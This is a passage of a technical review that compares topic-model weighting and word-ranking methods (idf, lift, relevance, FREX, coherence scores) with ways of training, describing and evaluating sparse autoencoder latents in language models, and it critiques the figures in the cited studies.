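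Idf can also make a list of active latents easier to read. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, found that the most frequent latents of a retriever's SAE tended to be abstract and hard to interpret, so they multiplied activations by idf before showing the latents to people. Given descriptions of a passage's latents and their weighted strengths, people picked the right passage out of ten candidates 94% of the time. The paper gives examples of the lists with and without idf but reports no accuracy for the unweighted lists, so the 94% supports the descriptions as a whole and doesn't show how much idf helped.

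### Weighting compared with deletion

Giving frequent latents a low weight keeps some information that deleting them would lose. *Latent Terms* reports a test of deletion on MS MARCO, a large set of web search queries and passages. Removing the most frequent 1% of latents, or 327 of them, from the index lowered nDCG@10 by 1.0%. Removing the top 5% lowered it by 4.7%, and the top 10% by 8.3%.

BM25 had already given these latents low weights, so these are the losses that remain after weighting. A latent that is active in half of the passages still helps a little, because it can rule out the other half. But the losses are small given how much of the index these latents take up. If the frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, the top 1% would account for about 58% of all entries and the top 10% for about 79%. The real curve is only roughly Zipfian, so these shares are a guide at best. The test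 also lacked a control that dropped an equal number of randomly chosen latents. Still, it supports removing a few hundred of the most common latents when speed or storage matters, and weighting the rest.

Idf has a weakness with latents that it doesn't have with words, because almost every latent will be active somewhere in a long enough document. With 16 of 32,768 latents active per token, the average latent is active on about 0.05% of tokens. If activations were scattered at random, an average latent would appear in 3% of 70-token passages and 39% of 1,000-token documents, and its idf would fall from 3.4 to under 1. Real latents tend to be active in clusters, so the fall would be smaller, but weak stray activations still make a latent look more common than it is.

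In *Visual Words Meet BM25*, Han, Park and Seo (2026) applied BM25 to the latents of an image model. The model processes a picture as 729 small patches, and they summed the activations over the patches. On photographs of birds, the top result showed the right species 51% of the time with 16 active latents per patch, but only 4% with 128. They attribute the drop to nearly every latent being active in nearly every picture at 128, which made all the idf weights close to zero.

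In their main system, Han and colleagues kept only the 16 strongest latents for each picture. BM25 and a dot product then gave results within 2% of each other on most of the seven benchmarks, so idf added very little. They think the cutoff had already removed the common latents, but that seems doubtful. A latent that is active all over every picture has a large sum and should survive the cutoff. Even after the cutoff, up to 1.8% of the latents in use appeared in more than half of the pictures.

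### Latents as words in a topic model

The mechanistic topic models of Zheng and colleagues apply LDA to latents. They count the tokens on which each latent's activation exceeds a threshold. These counts are whole numbers, so LDA can treat them like word counts, without the difficulty that Wilson and Chew's weights cause. The threshold also excludes weak stray activations.

But thresholds and counts don't remove the latents that are strongly active everywhere. For those, Zheng and colleagues rely on deletion and not on idf, with three rules:

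- A language model reads the descriptions of the latents and removes those about grammar, formatting, stopwords, mathematics or programming.
- They drop any latent that is active on more than 1% of the SAE's training data, a limit ten times as strict as the usual 10% for dense latents.
- They drop any latent that appears in more than 90% of the documents in the collection.

These rules removed nearly half of the dictionary, leaving about 8,750 of some 16,000 latents. The last rule seems to have done little, since between 8,743 and 8,750 latents remained on all eight collections. Zheng and colleagues call the filtering crucial and say the models do poorly on their benchmarks without it. They don't give figures for the individual rules, so we can't tell whether the frequent latents or the grammatical ones hurt performance. Idf could replace only the rules about frequency, because a latent for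 a rare point of grammar would get a high weight.

They do use a form of tf-idf in another of their three models, which first groups similar documents into clusters. It then describes each cluster by latents with a high value of

$$c_{k,i} \times \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{A}{c_i}\right)$$

where $c_{k,i}$ is the count of latent $i$ in cluster $k$, $c_i$ is its count in the whole collection, and $A$ is the average total count per cluster. The weights enter only after the clusters exist, so they change the descriptions and not the groups.

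Zheng and colleagues compared the models by showing GPT-4.1 a document and the topics that two models had assigned to it, then asking which topics captured the document better. The models that used latents did better than the matching models that used words in 42 of 48 comparisons. Their advantage was greatest for short comments, poems and stories, where it was equivalent to a win rate of about 75%. For a poem by Phillis Wheatley about being brought from Africa to America, LDA on words found religion and broad poetic themes, while LDA on latents also found topics on race and history.

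Summaries of bills in the US Congress were the main exception. When GPT-4.1 was shown the top words or latent descriptions directly, it preferred the word-based version of all three models, apparently because precise keywords suited the bills better than the vaguer latent descriptions. Both kinds of model had common words or latents removed first, so the comparison measures the benefit of using latents instead of words, not the effect of any remedy for stopwords.

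### Weighting inside SAE training

None of these methods changes the SAE itself. If common tokens have taken up much of its dictionary, weights applied after training can't add latents it never learned. The obvious remedy is to multiply each token's error by a weight before summing the loss. This is easier than in LDA because squared errors, unlike word counts, don't have to be whole numbers.

But the imbalance is too large for mild weights to correct. As noted earlier, a latent for "the" reduces the average error 6,000 times as much as one for a subject that comes up on one token in 100,000. Wilson and Chew's information weights would be about 4 for "the" and 17 for the rare subject, which only lowers the ratio to about 1,500. Weights that removed the imbalance completely would make training very noisy, because a token that appears once in 24 batches would count thousands of times as much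 as "the". Dooms and Wilhelm point out a further imbalance. Every training text begins with the same marker, so the SAE repeatedly sees identical vectors for the marker alone and for the marker followed by a common token.

Another problem is that the training data has no labels for concepts. Token frequency is easy to look up, but a passage about deception may consist entirely of common words. Researchers therefore need an indirect sign that a vector contains a rare concept.

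*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives more weight to the dimensions of the activation vector that vary most, on the theory that a dimension with a single meaning is rarely active but strongly so when it is. On Pythia-160M, this raised automated interpretability scores by 3.8% on average. Variance may be an unreliable sign of a single meaning, though, because most of the variance in that model lies along one direction, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* identified. Some of the extra weight may therefore go to a signal that nearly all tokens share.

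Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, changed the training data instead. They used about 9,000 tokens of physics papers to search a general web corpus for similar text, then further trained a public SAE for Gemma 2B on the 14 million tokens they found. The resulting SAE reconstructed physics text better than one further trained on general text, with the same number of active latents. It also covered more of the rare words in physics papers, where a word counts as covered if it is among the ten tokens that some latent promotes most. One of their search methods was BM25, but a retriever that compares vectors found better training data, particularly when the SAE was tested on physics questions in a different format.

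They also tested whether specialised SAEs help remove gender bias from a classifier. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, then removed the latents that made it rely on gender. On a balanced set, accuracy for the group it classified least accurately, such as male nurses, was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. When they retrained the classifier after removing the latents, the figures were 89.0% and 89.5%, so nearly all the advantage disappeared. They chose how many latents to remove using labelled balanced data, which someone with a biased dataset may not have.

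Even within physics some concepts are much rarer than others, so Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss. If $L_i$ is the loss on token $i$ of a batch of $N$, the tilted loss is

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

When $t$ is close to zero, this is nearly the ordinary average, and when $t$ is very large, it is nearly the largest loss in the batch. In between, each token influences training in proportion to $e^{tL_i}$. If four tokens have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3 and $t$ is 1, the last has 71% of the influence instead of 25%.

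In a very small SAE with 64 latents, the tilted loss lowered the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. In the physics SAE, it further increased the coverage of rare words and made the latents easier to explain. A language model's written explanations predicted latent activity better for the tilted SAE than for the general SAE or the specialised SAE without tilt. Choosing better data was not enough by itself, since the specialised SAE without tilt was no easier to explain than the general one.

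The tilt favours tokens with high loss, which are not always the ones with rare concepts. A corrupted piece of text or an unusually long vector also has a high loss, and with a very large $t$ it could dominate its batch. Muhamed and colleagues warn that training with the tilt takes more computation, may converge more slowly and can become numerically unstable. The tilt also made latents active on more tokens, because a broad latent can cover several rare concepts. Muhamed and colleagues regard this as trading precision for coverage. It suits someone who wants to detect anything unusual, but it gives less precise control than a separate latent for each rare concept would.

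## Choosing the words that describe a topic or a latent

A sound topic can be represented by a poor list of words. Each topic is a distribution over thousands of words, but a reader usually sees only the three to thirty most probable. One remedy is to re-sort the words, without retraining the model, so that the first ones are more typical of the topic than of the whole corpus. People have applied the same idea to the words that describe an SAE latent and to the choice of which latents to study. It works well against words that are common everywhere, but it can also produce convincing descriptions that are wrong.

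### Lift

The lift of word $w$ in topic $k$ is its probability in the topic divided by its probability in the whole corpus:

$$\text{lift}(w,k) = \frac{\beta_{k,w}}{p(w)}$$

Suppose "the" has a probability of 0.06 both in a genetics topic and in the corpus, so its lift, the ratio of the two, is 1. If "gene" has a probability of 0.004 in the topic and 0.0002 in the corpus, its lift is 20. Sorting by probability puts "the" far above "gene", and sorting by lift reverses the order. The logarithm of lift is nearly the same quantity as the deviations in Eisenstein and colleagues' model, but anyone can calculate it from an ordinary fitted LDA model.

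By Bayes' rule, lift is also the share of a word's occurrences that belong to the topic, divided by the topic's share of the corpus. If the genetics topic makes up 2% of the corpus, a lift of 20 means that 40% of the uses of "gene" belong to it. The highest possible lift for this topic is 50, for a word that occurs only there. A misspelling that occurs once in the corpus has the highest possible lift for whichever topic that occurrence belongs to. Sievert and Shirley (2014), in *LDAvis*, found lift noisy for this reason. Lift lowers the ranking of common words, but it can fill the top of the list with words so rare that the topic is still hard to interpret.

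### Relevance and FREX

Sievert and Shirley's solution is a compromise between probability and lift, which they call relevance:

$$r(w,k) = \lambda \log \beta_{k,w} + (1-\lambda) \log \frac{\beta_{k,w}}{p(w)}$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to an SAE's sparsity penalty. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 sorts words by probability, and setting it to 0 sorts them by lift. The table applies the formula to the genetics topic in an imaginary corpus of a million words.

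| Word | Probability in topic | Probability in corpus | Lift | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.6$ | $\lambda = 1/3$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 | −2.81 | −1.69 | −0.94 | 0 |
| "gene" | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 20 | −5.52 | −2.11 | 0.16 | 3.00 |
| A misspelling that occurs once | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | 50 | −9.90 | −4.38 | −0.69 | 3.91 |

"Gene" ranks above "the" only when the weight is below about 0.53. At a weight of 1/3, "gene" comes first, but at 0.6, the default in Sievert and Shirley's LDAvis software, "the" is still ahead. So relevance at its default setting does not replace a stop list.

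It does help with moderately common words. Sievert and Shirley fitted 50 topics to posts from 20 internet newsgroups. The most probable words in a topic about vehicles were "out", "up" and placeholders for email addresses and numbers. With a weight of 1/3, the top five were "oil", "plastic", "pipes", "fluid" and "lights". The first list didn't include "the" or "of", which suggests that they had already removed the most common words.

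An earlier score, FREX, combines frequency with exclusivity. Airoldi and Bischof (2012), in *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content*, define a word's exclusivity to a topic as its rate there divided by the sum of its rates in a set of comparison topics. They then replace both quantities with ranks between 0 and 1. A word with a frequency rank $F$ of 0.9 is at least as frequent in the topic as 90% of the vocabulary, and the exclusivity rank $E$ works in the same way. The score is

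$$\text{FREX} = \left(\frac{\omega}{E} + \frac{1-\omega}{F}\right)^{-1}$$

where $\omega$ is the weight on exclusivity, 0.5 by default. This is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two ranks, so a word can't make up for being rare by being exclusive. Suppose the misspelling has an exclusivity rank of 1 and a frequency rank of 0.2. Its ordinary average would be a respectable 0.6, but its FREX score is only 0.33. "The", with a frequency rank of 1 and an exclusivity rank of, say, 0.3, scores 0.46. "Gene" is high on both and scores close to 1.

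A word's exclusivity also depends on which topics are compared. Airoldi and Bischof worked with news articles that editors had filed under a tree of subjects, and they compared each topic with its neighbours in the tree. A word like "market" might distinguish business news from sport but not one kind of business news from another. Their topic model also reduces the noise in exclusivity by pulling a word's rate in each topic towards its rate in the broader topic above. FREX doesn't require that model, and *Evolving Voices Based on Temporal Poisson Factorisation* (2024) calculates a separate score for each period in a model whose topics change over time.

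### The study behind the default weight

Airoldi and Bischof report a large randomised experiment on Amazon's crowdsourcing site in which people found FREX summaries easier to interpret than frequency lists. Sievert and Shirley ran a smaller study to choose $\lambda$. For each of the 50 newsgroup topics, 29 colleagues saw five words, ranked with a random $\lambda$, and picked the matching newsgroup from three options. The right answer was the newsgroup that had contributed the most words to the topic. Sievert and Shirley avoided expert labels because experts would have labelled the topics by reading some ranked list of words, which would have biased the study towards that ranking.

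Everyone identified the seven easiest topics. Everyone got another topic wrong because "islam" or "quran" was among its top five words at every weight, although most of its text came from a newsgroup on Christianity. For the 14 topics of medium difficulty, the estimated share of correct answers was 70% at a weight of about 0.6, compared with 63% near 1 and 53% near 0.

Sievert and Shirley take this as evidence that sorting by probability is not the best choice. The effect of the weight was statistically significant ($p = 0.018$), but that test compares their fitted curve with a flat line, and much of the difference comes from the poor results at weights near 0, where lift dominates. The study is therefore better evidence against pure lift than against pure probability, and the true advantage over probability could be much smaller than seven points. LDAvis has a slider for the weight, which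 seems sensible because the best value may vary a lot between topics.

### Describing a latent

An SAE latent doesn't come with a distribution over words, so researchers usually describe it using the passages on which it is most active. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, shows these passages with an explanation that a language model wrote after reading them. The passages are full of common words, and they often share a phrase that can dominate the explanation.

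In an example from Wu and colleagues, a latent's top passages all contained "again", so its description was about repetition of that word. The N2G method trims each passage to the words that affect the activation most, but this can make the problem worse. Another latent's passages, such as "Prior to Chomsky's work" and "Before the GPS", all referred to earlier work. N2G masked part of "Chomsky" and the word "the", so the remaining words suggested that the latent was about "before" and "prior to" instead.

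Another approach is to list the tokens a latent promotes. The language model scores each possible next token by comparing that token's output embedding, a vector, with the final activation vector. Tokens can therefore be ranked by the dot product of their output embeddings with the latent's decoder direction. The equivalent of stopwords in these lists are tokens whose embeddings have a large dot product with nearly every latent's decoder direction, much as "the" can have a high probability in every topic.

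One kind of description covers what makes a latent active, and the other covers what it does to the output, which may be different. The subtitle of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) makes this distinction between an "activation regime" and a "causal axis". A third approach is to intervene in the model directly. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, researchers give a model that handles both images and text an empty image, activate one latent in its image-processing part, and ask the model what it sees.

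Sometimes, however, the correct description names particular words. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE* (an explanation method unrelated to the topic model of that name), had a language model propose several explanations for each latent, write new text to test them, and revise them according to the measured activations. Neuronpedia's explanation for one latent in Qwen3-4B was negative contractions with "n't", but the latent was active on "can't" and not at all on "won't" or "don't". Another latent, supposedly for land-based habitats, animals and planets, responded mainly to the word "terrestrial". A method that favours broad themes would probably get such latents wrong, and Dooms and Wilhelm's estimates suggest that there are many of them, at least in GPT-2 small.

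### Choosing words by mutual information

Wu and colleagues nevertheless want broader descriptions, because they believe that searches for top passages overlook subjects. They argue that a text of $N$ words has one subject but $N$ local linguistic patterns. This argument is not decisive, because the subject contributes to every word in their own formula for the probability of a text, so a latent for the subject could be active throughout. A better reason to expect a bias is that the same grammatical patterns recur in texts on every subject.

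Their method ignores passages and works from a fixed vocabulary, in which each word appears once however common it is in text. They look for the set of $M$ words that has the most mutual information with a latent, meaning the set that reveals most about which latent is in question. After some simplifying assumptions, they choose the words that maximise

$$\sum_{w} p(w \mid c)\, \log p(c \mid w)$$

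where $c$ is the latent. Both probabilities come from the dot products between output embeddings and latent directions. For $p(w \mid c)$, they exponentiate the dot products of one latent with all words and scale them to add up to one. For $p(c \mid w)$, they do the same for one word across all latents. The first factor is high for words the latent promotes, and the second is low for words that many latents promote. Wu and colleagues point out that tf-idf can be derived from the same kind of objective. Latents here take the place of documents.

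The formula as printed has a flaw. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so every term in the sum is zero or negative, and the terms closest to zero belong to words the latent hardly promotes at all. Suppose there are 65,536 latents and compare three words:

| Word | $p(w \mid c)$ | $p(c \mid w)$ | Printed formula | With $p(c \mid w)/p(c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of this latent | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.046 | 0.065 |
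| Promoted by all latents | 0.02 | 1/65,536 | −0.222 | 0 |
| Unrelated to this latent | 0.000001 | 1/65,536 | −0.00001 | 0 |

The printed formula would choose the unrelated word. In the last column, $p(c \mid w)$ is divided by the latent's prior probability $p(c)$, here 1/65,536, as in the usual definition of mutual information. This ratio is lift, with a latent in place of a topic, and it ranks the typical word first. Wu and colleagues' published lists mostly have some connection with a theme, so their code presumably uses something closer to the corrected formula.

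### What the explanation rates measure

Wu and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 8 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 113 million tokens of instructions and conversations. For each latent, they gave a language model from the GPT-4o family either the ten words their method had chosen or the top five passages from 12 million other tokens. The model wrote a summary and, in a separate session, graded how well it fitted the words or passages. They counted an explanation as successful if it received one of the top two of four grades.

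| Method | Latents active in the 12 million tokens | All latents |
|---|---|---|
| Top passages | 59.16% | 23.17% |
| Top passages trimmed by N2G | 38.79% | 15.13% |
| Mutual information | 67.39% | 66.98% |

Mutual information's large lead in the right-hand column comes mostly from latents that had no passages to explain. The top-passage rates imply that only about 39% of latents were active in the 12 million tokens. Among the active latents, the lead is eight percentage points.

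The same figures also cast doubt on the measure. For the overall rate to be 66.98%, the mutual information method must have succeeded on about 67% of the latents that were never active, almost the same as its rate on active ones. By Gao and colleagues' standard of 10 million tokens, these latents are dead. Some may respond to something very rare, but many are probably left over from random initialization, and a good test should give them lower scores. This test probably doesn't because the judge compares a summary with a list of words and never checks the latent's activity. The judge can also be generous, as when it gave the highest grade to a list that included "commonly", "cater", "widely", "normally" and "gallery", with the summary "Art evaluation and critique". Running the same procedure on random directions would show how often a language model finds a theme in any ten words.

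A steering experiment gives the method somewhat better support, since its result depends on the latents and not just the lists. To protect the model against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its safety rules, Wu and colleagues selected 141 latents with safety-related descriptions and kept them active while the model wrote its answers. The share of successful attacks fell from 81.6% to 73.2%. The share was 83.0% when they selected latents by their top passages instead, and 80.6% when they used N2G.

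So the word lists led to more useful latents in this case. But the same method gave no improvement in layers 16 and 24, and steering lowered the model's general helpfulness score from 6.5 to 6.0. A simple prompt reminding the model to respond responsibly did slightly better, with 73.0% of attacks succeeding and a helpfulness score of 6.3.

### Looking for latents that represent reasoning

Researchers also use contrast to decide which latents to look at. To find latents involved in reasoning, for example, they compare activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests whether the latents that stand out really have to do with reasoning. One of its three rankings uses a frequency ratio,

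$$\frac{f_R + 0.01}{f_N + 0.01}$$

where $f_R$ is the share of reasoning texts in which a latent's strongest activation exceeds a threshold, and $f_N$ is the share of other texts. This is very close to lift, except that the comparison is with a separate corpus. A latent that is active in every text has a ratio of 1. One that is active in 40% of reasoning texts and 1% of other texts has a ratio of 20.5. The added constant deals with lift's weakness for rare items, because a latent that is active in just one of 1,000 reasoning texts and no others gets a ratio of only 1.1.

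The reasoning texts were 1,000 excerpts from detailed solutions to hard math problems, and the others were 1,000 excerpts from the Pile, a large collection of general text. Each excerpt was 64 tokens long. The ranking used a public SAE for layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct and kept the top 100 latents that also passed statistical filters.

To test a latent, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They then inserted a few of these into ordinary text, which should hardly affect the latent if it represents reasoning. In the simplest versions, they put three tokens at the beginning, scattered them through the text, or replaced other words with them. In other versions, they inserted two-word or three-word phrases, or tokens along with the words that usually precede them.

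They measured the effect by Cohen's $d$, the difference in average activation between 500 altered and 500 unaltered texts, divided by the standard deviation. For each latent, they used the version with the largest effect:

| Effect of inserted tokens | Cohen's $d$ | Latents out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 65 |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 14 |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 17 |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 4 |

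Inserted tokens therefore had a measurable effect on 96% of the latents. The paper's term "token-driven" seems fair for the 65 latents with a large effect but too strong for the 17 with a small one. The test also does not show that a latent responds only to those tokens. The researchers compared activation levels directly on Gemma-3-12B-Instruct. Inserted tokens raised the candidates' average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 they had on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so for many latents the tokens accounted for only part of the response.

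Gemini 3 Pro then put the four remaining latents through a harder test. It guessed what each latent detected, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and paraphrased reasoning so that it should not. It succeeded against all four, so none counted as a genuine reasoning latent, and neither did any of the 248 latents tested this way in the main experiments. One latent that had seemed to detect planning in a worked answer was also active on instructions for hikers crossing a mountain pass, because both texts used phrases such as "first need to".

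This standard is demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and needed only three successes of each kind to stop early. It would be useful to know how many latents for an uncontroversial concept, such as French text, could pass the same test. The researchers also note that information about reasoning may be spread over many latents, or share a latent with a verbal cue, and that their tests can't rule out either possibility.

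### Why cues survive the comparison

The paper's main ranking, which uses Cohen's $d$ to compare activations on the two corpora, had a similar problem to the frequency ratio. Inserted tokens affected 90 of its top 100 latents for the same layer. The figure ranged from 45% to 90% across the main experiments, and from 43% to 56% for two Gemma 2 models, where large effects were rare.

The SAE may be part of the explanation. The paper models a reasoning vector as a fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", plus variation spread evenly over many other directions. An L1 penalty subtracts a set amount from each activation and sets any smaller activations to zero. Suppose the cue has strength 1, the variation has a total variance of 1 spread over 100 directions, and the penalty subtracts 0.3. The cue keeps 0.7 of its strength. Each of the other directions typically has a strength of about 0.1,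 so less than 0.3% of their combined variance survives. This shows how sparsity can favour a simple cue over varied content. But the model assumes the cue is the only thing all reasoning has in common, so it can't show that an SAE would miss a shared direction for reasoning if one existed.

Comparing mathematical solutions with the Pile to find reasoning latents would be unreliable even with a perfect SAE, because the solutions also differ from the Pile in notation, tone and stock phrases. Dividing by the frequency in the Pile removes a latent for "the", which is active in both, but keeps one for "Let's break down" or "We are given". When the researchers replaced the mathematics problems with reasoned answers to general questions, only 16 of the top 100 latents for this layer were the same, although latents that tracked reasoning itself should have appeared in both lists.

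Lift in a topic model also depends on the comparison text. In a corpus of patents, "invention" has a lift near 1 in most topics, so it drops out of their word lists. Measured against general English, it would have a high lift in nearly all of them. A comparison text that is closer to the texts of interest removes more of these cues, but two corpora seldom differ in only one respect. To find out which difference a latent responds to, researchers have to change one thing at a time, for instance by removing "wait" from a solution without changing its argument.

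## Coherence scores and automated interpretability scores

Nobody can read every topic in a large model, let alone every latent in an SAE, so researchers rate them automatically. They usually give topics a coherence score, which is high when a topic's top words tend to occur in the same texts. They usually give latents an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a written explanation predicts where the latent is active. Both scores can be high when there is little worth finding. An early and popular coherence score is highest for stopwords, and SAEs trained on networks with random weights can get about the same interpretability scores as SAEs trained on real language models.

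### Words that share documents

Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, wanted to find bad topics using only the corpus itself. Let $v_1, \dots, v_M$ be a topic's most probable words in order, $D(v)$ the number of documents that contain $v$, and $D(v, v')$ the number that contain both words. The topic's coherence is

$$\sum_{m=2}^{M} \sum_{l=1}^{m-1} \ln \frac{D(v_m, v_l) + 1}{D(v_l)}$$

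Each fraction is roughly the share of documents containing the higher-ranked word that also contain the lower-ranked one. The added 1 prevents a logarithm of zero.

One of their topics, from abstracts of medical grants and papers, began "aging, lifespan, globin" and mixed research on ageing with research on blood. "Aging" appears in 487 documents, of which 53 also contain "lifespan", so this pair contributes $\ln(54/487)$, or −2.2. None of the 487 contains "globin", so that pair contributes $\ln(1/487)$, or −6.2.

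Two medical experts rated 148 of the topics and called 90 of them good. If we pick one good topic and one of the others at random, the good one has the higher coherence 87% of the time. However, the topics that Mimno and colleagues print contain no grammatical words, so they seem to have tested the score on text without stopwords.

The score fails with stopwords. If two words are in all $N$ documents, the fraction is $(N+1)/N$ and its logarithm is practically zero. Apart from the effect of the added 1, this is the maximum, because the documents that contain both words can't outnumber those that contain one of them. A topic of "the", "of", "and" and "to" would reach it in any corpus where every document uses all four. Words that always occur together would also reach it, however rare they are, but Fan and colleagues point out that this is unlikely among a topic's most probable words.

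Common words can get a high coherence score without being related. When two words occur independently, the share of the first word's documents that also contain the second equals the second word's share of all documents, which is high if the second word is common. The table gives invented examples for a corpus of 10,000 documents, along with two alternative scores.

| Pair of words | Documents with each | Documents with both | Mimno and colleagues' score | PMI | Normalised PMI |
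|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In every document | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.00 | 0 | undefined |
| Common, unrelated | 9,000 | 8,100 | −0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare, closely related | 100 | 50 | −0.67 | 3.91 | 0.74 |
| Rare, unrelated | 100 | 1 | −3.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Together in one document | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 9.21 | 1 |

The unrelated common words score higher than the rare ones that occur together 50 times as often as chance would predict.

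### Correcting for chance

The alternatives use pointwise mutual information, which in this case compares two words with each other:

$$\text{PMI}(v, v') = \ln \frac{p(v, v')}{p(v)\,p(v')}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability that a text contains $v$. Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, estimated these probabilities from Wikipedia instead of the corpus. With those estimates, PMI agreed with human ratings about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Normalised PMI (NPMI) divides PMI by $-\ln p(v, v')$, which keeps it between −1 and 1.

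PMI is closely related to the first score. If we ignore the added 1, each term in Mimno and colleagues' sum is the logarithm of the share of $v_l$'s documents that contain $v_m$. Subtracting the logarithm of the share of all documents that contain $v_m$, which is the value expected by chance, gives exactly the PMI of the two words. PMI therefore includes a null model, which shows what a score would be if there were nothing to find, while the first score lacks one. Schofield and colleagues' coherence measure also corrected for chance, and its value roughly doubled when they deleted stopwords from the *New York Times*.

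The drawback of this correction is that PMI is highest for words that occur only once or twice and happen to occur together. On the medical topics, PMI ranked a good topic above a worse one only 64% of the time. Mimno and colleagues conclude that the subtraction itself makes the score worse, which may be true for a corpus with the stopwords already removed.

### Scores for topics full of stopwords

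Fan and colleagues tested these scores on the models they fitted with and without priors against stopwords. Their own proposed score is the average log lift of a topic's top 30 words. The table compares ordinary LDA with LDA using the tf-idf prior. Higher is better for all three scores, so −45.5 is a better coherence than −143.3.

| Corpus and model | Stopwords among top words | Coherence, top ten words | PMI | Average log lift |
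|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism forums, ordinary LDA | 76% | −45.5 | −1.56 | 1.94 |
| Autism forums, tf-idf prior | 10% | −143.3 | −2.08 | 6.71 |
| Accident reports, ordinary LDA | 39% | −68.2 | −2.66 | 2.89 |
| Accident reports, tf-idf prior | 5% | −171.9 | −3.21 | 5.87 |
| Conference abstracts, ordinary LDA | 8% | −71.2 | −2.06 | 2.96 |
| Conference abstracts, tf-idf prior | 4% | −86.7 | −2.35 | 6.60 |

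On the autism forums, the model with the most stopwords had the best coherence of the models scored. Ten words form 45 pairs, so ordinary LDA's score of −45.5 is about −1.0 per pair, and the tf-idf prior's −143.3 is about −3.2. For ordinary LDA, this means that the lower-ranked word in a typical pair appears in about 36% of the documents that contain the higher-ranked one, compared with about 4% for the tf-idf prior. Much of this gap comes from word frequency. "And" and "the" appear together in 58% of the forum posts, but "autism" and "child" do so in only 3%.

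Fan and colleagues are wrong to argue that stopwords also maximise PMI. Two words that are in every document have a PMI of zero, and rare words can score far higher. Ordinary LDA still had a higher average PMI than the tf-idf prior on all three corpora, probably because the averages are negative and a pair of stopwords with a PMI near zero raises them.

Log lift ranks the models in the opposite order, which matches the stopword counts on these comparisons. But it has the opposite bias, towards rare words. On all three corpora, it was higher for the tf-idf prior than for a stop list with tuned priors, although the stop list produced more of the words experts picked out. On the accident reports, the log lift was 5.87 for the tf-idf prior and 3.46 for the stop list.

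The lift scores are also suspiciously large. If the logarithms are natural, 6.71 means that a typical top word is about 820 times as probable in its topic as in the corpus. Lift can't exceed 1 divided by the topic's share of the corpus, so a typical topic would have to either make up about 0.1% of the corpus or less, or get much of its word list from the prior. Fan and colleagues sensibly recommend using lift alongside other scores. Similarly, the documentation for the topic-modelling package stm, on the website Quantargo, warns that a few topics full of the most common words are enough for good coherence, and suggests checking exclusivity as well.

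### Differences that people did not find

NPMI later became the standard score, and researchers used it to show that new models were better than LDA. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers on neural topic models. All 40 claimed better coherence than earlier models, but none included a systematic human evaluation. NPMI depends heavily on which texts are used to estimate word probabilities, yet only about a quarter of the papers that used an automated score named those texts.

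Hoyle and colleagues then compared LDA with two neural models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. They prepared the text the same way for each model, tried 164 settings per model and kept the ones with the highest NPMI. On Wikipedia, with 50 topics, the average NPMI of the top five words was 0.156 for LDA and 0.256 for one of the neural models. They also asked people to rate the topics and to spot words planted in them, and NPMI was higher for some models in cases where these human judgements did not show a better model.

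Their examples suggest a reason. One of LDA's best topics, "album, band, music, song, released", had an NPMI of 0.285, while one of the neural model's best, "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae", had 0.456. Words like "basidia" hardly occur outside articles on fungi, so they score close to the maximum together, but that doesn't make the topic clearer to a reader than the one about music. Hoyle and colleagues also point out that the word representations in many neural models are closely related to PMI. These models could therefore get a high NPMI without explaining the corpus well.

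### How detection and fuzzing work

After a language model writes an explanation for a latent, a judge uses the explanation to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The judge can be a second model or the same one in a new session. In detection scoring, the judge guesses which passages contain a token that activates the latent. The score is the share of passages for which $\hat y_c = y_c$, where $y_c$ is 1 if passage $c$ contains such a token and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_c$ is the judge's guess.

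Fuzzing tests the explanation token by token. Special characters mark some tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. An older method asks a model to predict the activation at every token and correlates the predictions with the real values, but it takes much more compute.

The result of a detection test depends on which inactive passages are used. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't, so guessing gives 50%. Random passages make the test easy. For example, a latent might be active only on baseball, which comes up in 0.5% of passages, while its explanation is just "sports". Other sports come up in 5% of passages. A judge given this explanation gets all 50 baseball passages right and is wrong about only two or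 three of the others, for a score of about 97.5%. But only 9% of the passages in the corpus that fit the explanation activate the latent.

Latents tied to one word should be the easiest for the judge. If a latent is active only on "papers", the judge just has to look for that word.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on anything that a language model has learned. (Transformers are the kind of network that most language models use.) They took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and made several versions of each:

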